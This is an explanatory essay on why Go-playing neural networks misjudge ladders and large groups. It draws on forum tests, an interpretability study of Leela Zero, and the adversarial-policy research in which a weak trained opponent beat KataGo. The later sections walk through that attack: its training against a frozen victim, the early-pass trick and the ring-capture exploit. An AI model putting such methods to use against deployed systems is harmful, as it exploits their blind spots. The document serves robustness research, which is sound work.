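A person reads a ladder by imagining one line of play and checking where it ends. This takes more care than skill. In the Life in 19x19 thread *Practicing reading ladders*, a beginner called philosophyandgo complained of accidentally skipping a line when following a ladder across an empty part of the board. One member suggested checking the result by looking for stones on or next to the diagonals along which the chasing stones would advance. Another recommended reading stone by stone instead, because such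 shortcuts cause confusion in many positions.

Several members recommended an exercise from a book by the Japanese professional Toshiro Kageyama. The learner moves the stones at the far end closer along the diagonal until the ladder is five or six steps long, reads it, then moves them further away and reads it again. The exercise works because the position repeats every four moves, shifted one point up and one to the right, so someone who can read a short ladder only has to keep their place to read a long one.

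A tree search has no special rule for ladders. It treats the moves in a ladder like any other moves, with only the priors and the values found so far to indicate that they are forced. Once a person sees that White's stones die at the edge, they disregard any earlier impression of the position, whereas the search averages the capture with every other evaluation it has made along the way.

### AlphaGo received the answer as input

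The first AlphaGo ran a hand-coded search for ladders before its neural networks evaluated a position, so the networks did not have to learn them. The policy network received each position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 points, and the value network received one more. Two of these grids held the ladder search's results, one marking the points where a move would capture stones in a ladder and the other the points where a move would escape from one. Silver and co-authors (2016) describe the ladder input as a "simple tactical feature" and present the other inputs as direct representations of the rules. They did not measure the ladder grids' contribution separately. Adding 28 grids, including the two for ladders, to a policy network that already had 20 raised its accuracy in predicting human moves from 54.7 to 55.4 per cent.

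AlphaGo Zero no longer had these inputs or the liberty counts. Silver and colleagues list the concepts it discovered on its own, including life and death, ko and capturing races. They note with surprise that it understood ladders only "much later in training", but they don't say when or give an error rate.

The delay is plausibly a result of self-play from random weights. Two random players will almost never play 59 correct ladder moves in a row, so early games contain almost no long ladders to learn from. At first, the search can detect only captures a few moves away. Once the network recognises those, a search of the same size can resolve slightly longer ladders, and the process repeats up to ladders that cross the board. Other tactics are also learned from short cases to long ones, but few ordinary tactics run for this many moves.

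AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but kept the hand-coded inputs, including those for ladders. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, so a program without ladder inputs could still become the stronger player. But the score does not show which of the two read ladders better, because a program can lose points in ladders and win them back elsewhere.

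### Twenty wins and some sudden drops

*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the program's first release on 2 May 2018. A version that its developers call the prototype played five games against each of the professionals Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. ELF OpenGo had 50 seconds per move and did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had no time limit, and Facebook offered them significant extra pay for winning.

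Tian and colleagues plot the program's value estimates for eight of the 20 games. They take sudden drops in some of them as signs of "various weaknesses", giving ladders as their example. Such a drop reveals an earlier mistake. If the estimates were exact, they would already allow for the professional's best reply, so only a mistake by the program could lower them.

The paper does not identify which drops came from ladders, and it omits the players' names at their request. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often ladders caused trouble. They do show that the professionals gained advantages and then lost them. The program played the rest of the game well enough to recover, so the weakness does not show in its perfect record.

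In the thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, tested the first public network and the prototype's released successor on a ladder from a professional game. Uberdude ran both in Leela Zero's search, which Wu notes can also use ELF OpenGo's networks. The first network favoured running out stones that a working ladder would capture. The newer one briefly favoured this too but rejected it after a few thousand visits, so a search that stopped at the wrong moment might still have played it.

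### The test on 100 ladders

The developers could not trace how the prototype had learned ladders, because they had changed its code during training and could not repeat the process. They therefore trained a new network from scratch over 1.5 million steps, each adjusting the weights using 2,048 positions, for a total of about three billion positions. They selected the version from step 1.29 million as final. It was roughly 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

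For the ladder test, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games containing ladders from the Computer Go Server, where they had entered the prototype to play other programs. They took the decisive position in the ladder from each game. Rotating and reflecting the board gave eight versions of each position, or 800 in total. They then tested networks saved at different stages of training and counted how often the program chose a move that made it vulnerable to the ladder.

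The results appear only in a chart, with a scale marked up to 60 per cent, and the text gives no exact rates. Mistakes became less frequent over training, but the rate fluctuated widely and never reached zero. The program generally made fewer mistakes with 6,400 visits per move than with 1,600, though it still made some late in training.

This improvement came without any change to the network, so some of the errors at 1,600 visits were at least partly failures of search. But the gain looks modest compared with how much extra visits improve playing strength overall. Tian and colleagues estimate that doubling the visits adds about 200 Elo points, so two doublings would add about 400, enough to win ten games for every one lost.

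The paper doesn't explain how the developers chose the 100 games. If they picked games in which the prototype had gone wrong, the set is harder than the average ladder, and the mistake rate on it doesn't estimate how often ELF OpenGo misjudges ladders in normal play. The paper also doesn't report results by ladder length, or separately for chasing stones that escape and running with stones that die. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) still uses ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of imperfections in programs trained this way, but it cites the same experiment and adds no measurements.

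### Worse after each cut in the learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the network's weights. The developers started with a rate of 0.01 and cut it to 0.001 after 500,000 steps and to 0.0001 after a million. Ladder play generally improved while the rate stayed the same, got worse after a cut, and then recovered.

This is odd, because a lower learning rate normally lets a network fit its training data more precisely. Tian and colleagues do not explain it. Smaller steps may have improved the network's judgement of common positions at the expense of rarer ones, including ladders. The training games may also have changed. ELF OpenGo trained on its most recent 500,000 games and produced about 13 new games per training step, so new games would have replaced the whole collection within about 40,000 steps of each cut in the learning rate. If the improved network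 played fewer ladders, later networks would have had fewer to learn from. The paper does not report how many ladders these games contained, so this remains a guess.

Like its ladder play, the network's win rate against fixed opponents fluctuated, and cutting the learning rate did not steady it. Between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a rating based on matches between many saved networks fell, but the usual self-play rating, which compares each network with the one before it, did not show the decline.

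### The chance of following 60 correct moves

A blog post by Facebook (2019) offers an explanation based on search. Monte Carlo tree search is probabilistic, so even if each correct move in a long sequence is likely, the probability of picking all of them is low. If a visit follows the correct move with probability p at each of 60 steps, independently, it follows the whole ladder with probability p⁶⁰. This is about 5 per cent when p is 0.95, 30 per cent when p is 0.98 and 55 per cent when p is 0.99.

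These figures describe one visit, but the search makes thousands. However, a visit normally stops once it adds a new position to the tree, so the search has to build the ladder one move at a time. If a position in the ladder receives n visits, the first ends there and about p(n − 1) of the others continue along the ladder. Repeating this calculation 60 times gives the number of visits that reach the end.

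| p | Chance of following all 60 steps | Visits reaching the end out of 1,600 | Visits reaching the end out of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 56 | 277 |
| 0.98 | 30% | 442 | 1,870 |
| 0.99 | 55% | 831 | 3,457 |

A 5 per cent chance is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, since 56 visits still reach the capture. At 0.90, however, the search gets only about 48 moves into the ladder with 1,600 visits and about 61 with 6,400, so only the larger search would find the result of a 60-move ladder. This fits the improvement the developers measured, though they did not report p for their positions.

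Reaching the end may also not be enough. Suppose that White is considering whether to run, and that the value network gives White a winning chance of 0.70 everywhere along the ladder except at the capture, where it is 0.05. With 56 of 1,600 visits reaching the end, White's average is

(1,544 × 0.70 + 56 × 0.05) / 1,600 = 0.68

so the search has found the refutation and still recommends running. More visits would lower the average, starting with the positions nearest the capture and working back towards the first move.

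The model leaves out three things that make ladders easier. First, p changes during the search. If Black gives atari from the wrong side, White's escape should quickly lower the value of that move, and later visits will favour the correct one. Second, the steps are not independent. The same local pattern repeats, so a network that gives the forced move a high prior at one step will probably do so at the next. Third, the search doesn't have to reach the capture if the value network can evaluate the rest of the ladder correctly. If it can do this for the last 20 moves, the search has to cover only 40, and the chance at p = 0.95 rises from 5 to 13 per cent.

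A value network that could read a whole ladder would not need search to evaluate it. Long ladders take a lot of computation to search, but that does not explain why ELF OpenGo's network failed to learn a rule that beginners pick up from a few examples.

### Two explanations for the network's failure

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning a built-in tendency that would make ladders easier to learn. They think the network memorises specific situations instead. Facebook says it is likely that "each extra length of ladder requires extra training", so what the network learns from short ladders would not carry over to longer ones.

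ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders probably didn't come from a lack of reach. Its network had 20 blocks, or about 40 convolutional layers, far more than the 15 needed to cover the diagonal from D4 to the upper-right corner. In principle, it could carry a signal about the stones at the far end of the ladder back to the start.

Carrying it is harder to learn, though. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every point on the board, so a network that recognises a short ladder in one place can usually recognise it in another. But each layer has its own weights, so to handle a longer ladder, the network may need further layers to learn the same step again. A conventional ladder search repeats one procedure until the chase ends, and Kageyama's exercise teaches people to do the same. If this is right, the two explanations are compatible, because the missing bias would explain why each length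 needs its own training.

As evidence for the missing bias, the paper notes that the network learned ladders late and still made mistakes with them after 20 million games. This shows that ladders were hard for this network under this training, but not that convolution was the cause, because the developers did not train a different kind of network on the same games. They also did not try giving the network ladder results as input, as AlphaGo's designers had and KataGo's later did.

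The evidence for memorisation is more indirect. A network that had learned a general rule should play ladders fairly consistently, so the relapses after each cut in the learning rate suggest that this one had learned something more fragile. However, its overall strength also fluctuated. It cannot have memorised whole positions, because the test positions came from another program's games and its results on them still improved. At most, it memorised local patterns of particular lengths. In that case, it should make more mistakes on longer ladders, and the longest ladder it can read should increase gradually during training, but the paper tests neither prediction.

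A shortage of long ladders in the training games could produce the same results. Once both sides can read a ladder reasonably well, neither has much reason to play it out, so few games show how a long ladder ends. Unplayed ladders still affect who wins, but the final result alone does not show that one distant stone made the difference. Facebook released the 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks, so researchers could count the ladders of each length and check whether the networks make more errors on the rarer lengths.

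## Ladders in Leela Zero

Leela Zero's networks were public, so anyone could set up a ladder, see which moves the policy network suggested and follow how the search handled them. Users found that the program had the same weakness as ELF OpenGo. Their tests and a later study of the network's internal calculations reveal more about the cause.

### Games with failed ladders

In early January 2018, Leela Zero used a small network with five blocks, or 11 convolutional layers. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread on Life in 19x19, a member pointed to a game between two Leela Zero networks in which one side seemed to play a ladder breaker. A 5-dan player replied that the move did not break the ladder. Uberdude, the British amateur who also tested ELF OpenGo's networks, suspected that the Leela Zero networks had learned where ladder breakers usually go without reading out whether they work. A few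 days later, he posted a game in which Leela Zero had trouble with a ladder against a human.

Uberdude also ran later networks against strong amateurs on the Go server Fox. *LeelaZero adventures on Fox* (Kirby, Spight and Uberdude) discusses the games. In two of them, network 157 gave atari to start a ladder that didn't work, then abandoned the chase. It still won one easily. It lost the other, but in that game Uberdude had also clicked on the wrong point, which lowered its win probability by about 10 percentage points.

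Network 188 made the same kind of mistake with nearly 2,000 visits per move. It gave atari in a standard corner sequence, and its search did not find that the ladder failed until the opponent had extended the stone. It accepted a bad local result but was winning again about a dozen moves later. Its mistake came before the atari, when it chose a variation that is questionable unless the ladder works. Uberdude thought the network could not read the ladder from that point with so few visits. A program can therefore read a ladder already on the board but miss the same ladder deeper in its search tree.

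Other replications of AlphaGo Zero had similar trouble. Minigo's *Results* reports that a ladder weakness lasted throughout the project's first full-board run, which ended in January 2018. Minigo's network had 20 blocks, like ELF OpenGo's, so it also had enough reach. The developers had not seen the weakness on a 9-by-9 board, where ladders are short.

### Whether self-play can correct the mistake

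Bill Spight, a member of Life in 19x19, suggested that Leela Zero misjudged ladders because of "mutual blindness". If neither side in a self-play game can tell whether a ladder works, neither plays it out, so the network gets few examples to learn from. Another member, moha, had expected the program to learn that ladders were risky and avoid unclear ones, but it is rarely punished for misjudging a ladder because its self-play opponent can't read the ladder either.

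In the later posts of *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a member argued that a network would first learn to treat all unclear ladders as working, because running from a working ladder is a much worse mistake than chasing stones that eventually escape. That comparison is doubtful, since a failed chase leaves the attacker with weaknesses all along the ladder. Still, Uberdude recalled that around network 157, Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing.

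Training should still include some examples, because a losing side has a reason to gamble on a ladder it can't read, as moha pointed out. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness* (2018), moha also recalled a time when Leela Zero's preference for ladders went back and forth, probably depending on whether more ladders had succeeded or failed in a network's training data. The matches used to select new networks may have added to these swings. They stopped early if one network took a clear lead, and games decided by an early ladder finished first, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones.

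*Confirmation bias in neural nets?* contains another, more direct objection to the idea of a trap. In it, Uberdude, moha and iopq discuss whether a network would give ladder moves a high prior regardless of whether they work. moha thought this unlikely because training pulls the priors towards the result of the search. If the search finds that a ladder fails, the prior of the failing move should drop, even if nobody plays the ladder out on the board.

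This correction depends on the search finding the failure. A test of successive networks on the same ladder shows when it did.

### Seven networks on the same ladder

In March 2020, xela's *How LZ reads out ladders* compared seven Leela Zero networks, from an early one with five blocks to a recent one with 40. The test position has a black stone on F4, near the lower-left corner, with liberties at F5 and G4. White can play G4 to start a ladder towards the upper right. In one version, White has stones there, on P17 and R16, and the ladder works, so G4 is the only good move. In the other, black stones on Q16 and R17 break the ladder, so G4 is a mistake.

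Each network searched each version with 2,000 visits. The table gives the prior for G4 in both versions and the search result when the ladder fails.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for G4, ladder works | Prior for G4, ladder fails | Share of visits to G4, ladder fails | Move chosen, ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 12% | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 25% | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 25% | C6 |
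| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 93% | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 99% | G4 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 97% | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | H3 |

In the first six networks, the prior for G4 hardly depends on whether the ladder works, and in five of them it is slightly higher when the ladder fails. These policy networks respond to the shape around F4 and do not usefully distinguish between the stones at the far end of the ladder. Network 258 does distinguish between those stones, without any search.

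Networks 57 and 91 found the right answer in both versions by searching. They often had to read the ladder almost to the end because their value networks did not predict the correct result until then. One move before White captured the stones in one line of the working ladder, network 91 gave Black a 69 per cent chance of winning. After the capture, it gave White 100 per cent.

Network 45 chose C3 in both versions, so its correct choice when the ladder failed does not show that it had read the ladder. When the ladder worked, its search kept giving atari from the wrong side. xela let the search run for a million visits, but 967,909 went to C3 and only 13,831 to the correct move, G4.

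The networks with 10 to 20 blocks were stronger players but started the failing ladder. Network 116 gave Black's escape at F5 a prior of 6 per cent, and the search visited it 34 times. The search followed the ladder for 21 moves, to the middle of the board, where the value network still gave White a 79 per cent chance of winning. The search therefore returned to Black's other replies and never reached the stones that would have saved Black. The policy network had become selective enough to give the escape a low prior, but the value network could not yet evaluate it correctly.

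These results also answer moha's objection. If the failing ladder had come up in a training game and the search had divided its visits as it did here, training would have corrected network 57's prior for G4, pulling it down from 57 per cent towards 25. But it would have reinforced the mistake in the stronger networks, pulling the prior up from 47 per cent towards 93 in network 116 and from 93 towards 99 in network 157. The result of the game might not have corrected the mistake either, because xela found that networks 116, 157 and 173 had the same blind spot when choosing Black's reply. Training games use noisier priors and fewer visits, so the exact shares of visits would have been different.

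The later network 258 avoided the mistake. xela wondered whether a bigger network was enough. But network 258 had also come after much more training, and according to the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online Go Server's forum, the project used ELF OpenGo's games as well as its own. Games from a program with the opposite bias could have supplied examples that Leela Zero's self-play lacked. Comparing the networks doesn't show whether the size, the extra training or ELF OpenGo's games made the difference.

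### How well the largest networks read ladders

The two test positions differ in several stones, so network 258 may have learned only that black stones in the upper right are bad for a ladder heading there. Uberdude suggested moving the stones left one point at a time to see whether the network's output changed exactly when they stopped breaking the ladder. The thread ends without results from that test.

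Another member, ez4u, tried something similar with network 266. Starting from the working ladder, ez4u had White play G4 and then added a black stone on P15, which breaks the ladder. White has to deal with the stone on F4, but the network kept choosing Q14 through 1.3 million visits. Q14 is a local reply to the new stone and does not restore the ladder. After Q14, the search gave Black's escape at F5 only three visits. When ez4u played F5 on the board, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 visits.

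So network 266 could read the ladder once the escape had begun, but the search gave the escape too few visits for this to matter. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position in 252 visits. KataGo receives ladder search results as input, so this did not test what its network had learned.

Ladders remained a problem after Leela Zero moved to 40 blocks. A user in the *Leela Zero progress thread* thought the program was mostly superhuman by then but that ladders still ruined some games. Leela Zero could also use ladders well. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude describes a game in which it let stones be captured in a ladder and used the time to defend against an invasion and take an open corner.

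The design of Leela Zero's network probably did not prevent it from learning ladders. Wu, who posts on Life in 19x19 as lightvector, had trained a convolutional network on professional games to mark every stone that could not escape capture. It learned to solve ladders almost as long as its layers could reach. Wu gave it liberties as input, which made the task easier than Leela Zero's. Even so, the experiment shows that a convolutional network can learn a general rule for ladders when trained directly to identify stones that cannot escape.

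Self-play trains networks only indirectly to check the far end of a ladder. xela noticed that networks often gave Black's first escape move a low prior but the next one a high prior, although the ladder worked and running further only lost more stones. xela suggested that strong networks seldom start a hopeless escape, so in their training games a player who has run once is usually right to keep running. The network can predict those games well without checking the far end of the ladder.

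### A channel that responds to ladder breakers

Du (2023) studied the internal calculations of Leela Zero's strongest 40-block network, run without search, to find out how its policy network detects a ladder breaker. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a paper about a chess network, cites this study.

Each block of this network passes 256 channels to the next, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. Du made 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder, and only one board in each pair had a breaker. Du varied where the ladder began and where the breaker stood. Black was always the attacker and moved next. The average prior for continuing the ladder was 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one. These are geometric means, calculated from average log priors of −0.925 and −3.375.

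The method is called activation patching. Du ran the network on a board with a breaker and saved its internal numbers, then ran it on the matching board without one and replaced some of the numbers with the saved ones. If L is the average logarithm of the prior, the effect of the replacement is

(L_patched − L_clear) / (L_breaker − L_clear)

where "clear" means no breaker. The effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 100 per cent if the network chooses moves as though the breaker were there. The stones on the board stay the same, so a large effect shows that the replaced numbers influence the move. A mere correlation between a channel and the presence of a breaker would not show this.

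Much of the network had little influence. Replacing a single channel throughout the network had an effect of less than 1 per cent for 104 of the 256 channels. But replacing channel 118 in only the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 per cent. That is enough to lower the average prior for the ladder move from 39.7 per cent to about

e^(−0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45) ≈ 5.6 per cent

The next most influential channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7 per cent. Du had changed just 1,805 numbers (five grids of 361), and the network largely stopped recommending a ladder that worked.

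The judgement also forms early. Information travels at most two points per block, so in one of Du's examples the breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth block. Channel 118 differed clearly between the two boards almost as soon as this was possible. The early blocks influence the final choice of move almost entirely through the later blocks, which use what channel 118 contains.

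It is less clear how channel 118 gets its information. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that seemed important for forming this information, but replacing the numbers along those paths had an effect of only 31.5 per cent. More than half of the channel's influence remains unexplained.

### A shortcut along the diagonal

Channel 118 apparently responds to stones that would matter if there were a ladder, while other parts of the network detect whether one exists. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same.

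Leela Zero's handling of ladders looks more like a shortcut along the diagonal than a move-by-move reading. A ladder that advances ten points along the diagonal takes about 40 moves, but channel 118 has its effect within the first 11 convolutional layers, so the network could not have followed the ladder at one move per layer. It could have passed information about a distant stone back along the diagonal at one point per layer, which takes only ten layers. People who only check the diagonals for stones use a similar shortcut.

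The shortcut is more general than a memory of particular positions because it works for ladders and breakers in different places, but the network had to learn it separately for each of the four diagonal directions. Du studied one direction, and two other researchers found similar early channels for the rest. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged ladders much less accurately when they had already run for fewer or more moves. A complete procedure for following ladders would not depend on how many moves had already been played. Du attributed the network's trouble with longer ladders to their rarity in real games.

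The evidence therefore favours a collection of rules of thumb, one of which is a fairly general detector for stones on a diagonal. The experiment only compared boards that had a breaker with boards that did not, so it does not show how precise the detector is. It did not test whether channel 118 distinguishes a stone that breaks the ladder from one that is a single line too far away. Later blocks must also be involved in ladders that cross the whole board, because information can travel at most 11 points by the end of the fifth block. In xela's test, the breaker on Q16 is 12 rows above G4.

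### Later work on look-ahead inside networks

Other studies have examined Go networks more broadly. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 annotated games to test whether concepts from human commentary match patterns inside two policy networks. A match does not show whether the networks use these concepts to choose moves. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke the output of KataGo's value network into contributions from combinations of stones. Most of the combinations it first found involved many stones, and the paper treats these as shapes specific to one game, unlike simple patterns that recur across games. This is compatible with a value network that relies on many specific rules, but it is not a test of ladders.

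Research on look-ahead has gone further in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program inspired by AlphaZero, uses information about later moves when it chooses the next one. The study used unusually complex positions and followed only one line of play in each. It did not test whether the network compares alternative lines, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued this work with similar methods.

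A network can also look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead in a chess network. If the same happens in Go, Leela Zero could register a ladder breaker in channel 118 and still recommend the ladder. Repeating Du's patching experiment on positions where the program makes mistakes could test this. The original experiment measured average behaviour over 50 pairs, and the network usually responded correctly to the breaker.

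*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) separates a chess network's activity into features and checks many of them against explicit rules, counting both false alarms and missed cases. The same test could measure how precise a ladder detector is in a Go network. A conventional ladder search could supply the correct answers, including for positions where a stone misses the ladder's path by one line.

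## Large groups misjudged by KataGo and other programs

Large groups cause a different kind of mistake from ladders, where the result depends on stones far from the fight. To judge whether a large group can die, a network must count its liberties or find two eyes, which may lie at opposite ends of a long chain of stones. Networks made this mistake for years but lost few games because of it. In 2022, researchers trained a program to provoke the mistake, and it beat KataGo in more than 95 per cent of their games by capturing groups that formed a ring.

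### Early mistakes with large groups

Users of Leela Zero found positions in which the program failed to detect that a very large group was in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. Leela Zero's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, is not given liberty counts and has to work them out. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) lists such mistakes among the known failures of Go programs and adds that an intermediate player would easily judge the positions correctly.

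Some people attributed these errors to networks with too few layers. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, Uberdude recalled that two older programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had struggled with the life and death of large groups after their developers added neural networks. People suggested at the time that a group's two eyes could be too far apart for the layers to carry information between them. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread that Robert Jasiek started, Wu describes experiments showing that this can happen. Wu trained small networks with too few layers to carry information across the board. They predicted that stones near a group's eyes would survive, but their predictions became uncertain for more distant stones in the same chain, although connected stones live or die together.

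Another forum thread, *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, shows a related mistake. In a handicap game against the program PhoenixGo, Leela Zero put its chance of winning as high as 90 per cent but missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with 10,000 visits. The thread does not give the size of the group.

KataGo's inputs give it some protection against these errors. They mark each chain of connected stones that has one, two or three liberties, so the network does not have to compute whether the chain is in atari. But many capturing races begin with more liberties than that, and a group can consist of several loosely connected chains, so the network still has to evaluate such groups itself.

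### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an automatic method could find weaknesses in a program as strong as KataGo; they did not set out to study large groups. They trained a program, called the adversary, by having it play against a copy of KataGo, called the victim, whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output, but it had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

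The adversary also used a modified tree search. An ordinary program searches for its opponent's best reply. At positions where KataGo was to move, the adversary's search instead picked a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. A plan that any good reply would refute can therefore score well if KataGo is unlikely to play one.

The adversary's network had six blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and it started from random weights. At first it would have lost every game to that network, so the team began with early versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network without search, the team raised KataGo's visits per move in steps, up to 131,072.

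The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules in use leave most dead stones on the board. An empty area that touches both colours then counts for neither side. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through the rest of the board and passed. KataGo, playing without search, usually passed too and lost, because the territory around those stones didn't count. It lost 247 games in a sample of 250 this way. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although one more pass would make it lose by 86.

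The trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The team also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A second adversary, trained the same way against the patched KataGo, learned to attack cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring around other stones.

### Why the training arrived at rings

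The second adversary found other weaknesses before it found the ring. A Go expert on the team looked at games from successive stages of its training. Early on, it had no recognisable plan and won mainly against weak KataGo networks that misjudged liberties in all sorts of positions. After about 220 million training steps, it was inducing KataGo to build large groups with few liberties, surrounded by kos and by single stones in atari. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and the adversary then captured everything. Only a minority of these groups were rings.

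This attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the capture usually came immediately and a search of that size could find it in time. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings, and by about 500 million it was also beating KataGo with search. Exploiting other weaknesses worked against the network alone, but rings worked most reliably as KataGo searched more.

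An early, much weaker KataGo network became harder for the adversary to beat during this period. The adversary now had to give up most of the board to set its trap. The weak network, though far ahead, kept making defensive captures that it did not seem to need, and some of them happened to save the large group. The expert compared this with beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. A stronger program gains points by playing elsewhere, which leaves the group open to capture if the program has wrongly judged it safe.

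Odd moves alone do not beat KataGo. The team wrote simple programs that played random moves near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves, but none of them did well against the patched version. The adversary built rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### A game move by move

In one typical annotated game, KataGo played Black with the patch and 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. This was reasonable, since a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

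At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board in a square four, a shape with room for only one eye. By ordinary standards the group was dead. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edge and let Black dominate the centre. The team's expert suspects this made the later attack easier, because KataGo responds to fewer of an opponent's moves in areas where it is already strong.

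White used the supposedly dead stones as bait, and Black's stones around them gradually joined into a ring in the top left. From move 74, White used the same stones to help trap the ring, and over more than 100 moves it also closed off the outside. The black ring then had white stones both inside and around it, and no connection to the rest of Black's position.

Move 189 was the last at which KataGo, playing Black, could still have won with correct play. It had a straightforward way to save the ring and win by a huge margin, which someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo chose a different move, and after that nothing could save the ring, though the game lasted another 109 moves.

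### 1,007 wins in 1,052 games

In the main test, the finished adversary played the patched KataGo, using 600 visits per move to KataGo's 4,096. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or about 96%, with a sampling uncertainty of little more than one percentage point either way.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
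|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 | 3.5% |

The patch to KataGo created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side plays first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo could not pass. Another adversary learned to exploit this. The ring attack works slightly better in games against the unpatched KataGo, so it does not depend on that flaw.

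Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2 per cent of the games, roughly one million against 57 million. Most of the adversary's computation went to KataGo's own searches late in the training.

KataGo's few wins are not good evidence that it detected the danger. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost at 1,600 visits, and in all of them KataGo had built a complete ring or one missing a single stone. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that a player far ahead might have made anyway to finish the game.

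The adversary is bad at Go in general. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that the adversary was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its search treated its human opponent as KataGo with a single visit. It would probably have lost even with a better model of people, because its attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. Novices can beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo, which beats professionals, don't come from being better at Go.

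### KataGo's estimates during these games

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this with a standard prediction error. If KataGo gives the eventual winner a probability p, the error is

−ln p

If KataGo puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, the error is 0.69 whatever the result. If it puts its chance at 99 per cent, the error is 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. Across the lost games, the average error stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the level of ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This timing is consistent with KataGo's estimates collapsing one move before the capture, because play usually continued long after the capture.

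The measure overstates KataGo's errors in one respect, because it compares each estimate with the actual result, and KataGo often was winning with correct play until the decisive move. Its confidence at move 100 of the annotated game was a bad forecast of how it would play, but Black did have a winning position. Between the decisive move and the collapse, however, KataGo rated a lost game as almost certainly won.

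Search did not correct this in time, although KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Nearly every position in the search still contained the same ring, so the value network's errors did not cancel when the search averaged them. More visits lower the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits per move.

In some games KataGo's estimate swung back and forth before it settled. In one randomly chosen game, it jumped repeatedly during a ko fight from move 248 to move 272. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. Its six-block network had learned from many such games how they tend to end, although it was predicting results against KataGo, which is not quite the same as judging the ring.

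### The same weakness in other programs

The adversary also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a few times without any training against them. The samples are small, and with five wins in 142 games, its true win rate against ELF OpenGo could plausibly be between 1 and 8 per cent. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

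The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes two of the adversary's wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. The board has 361 points and White gets a bonus of 6.5, so the adversary ended up owning the whole board in both games. The team had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero played on, and the games lasted 625 and 778 moves. The margins therefore reflect how Leela Zero plays in a lost position more than they reflect the attack.

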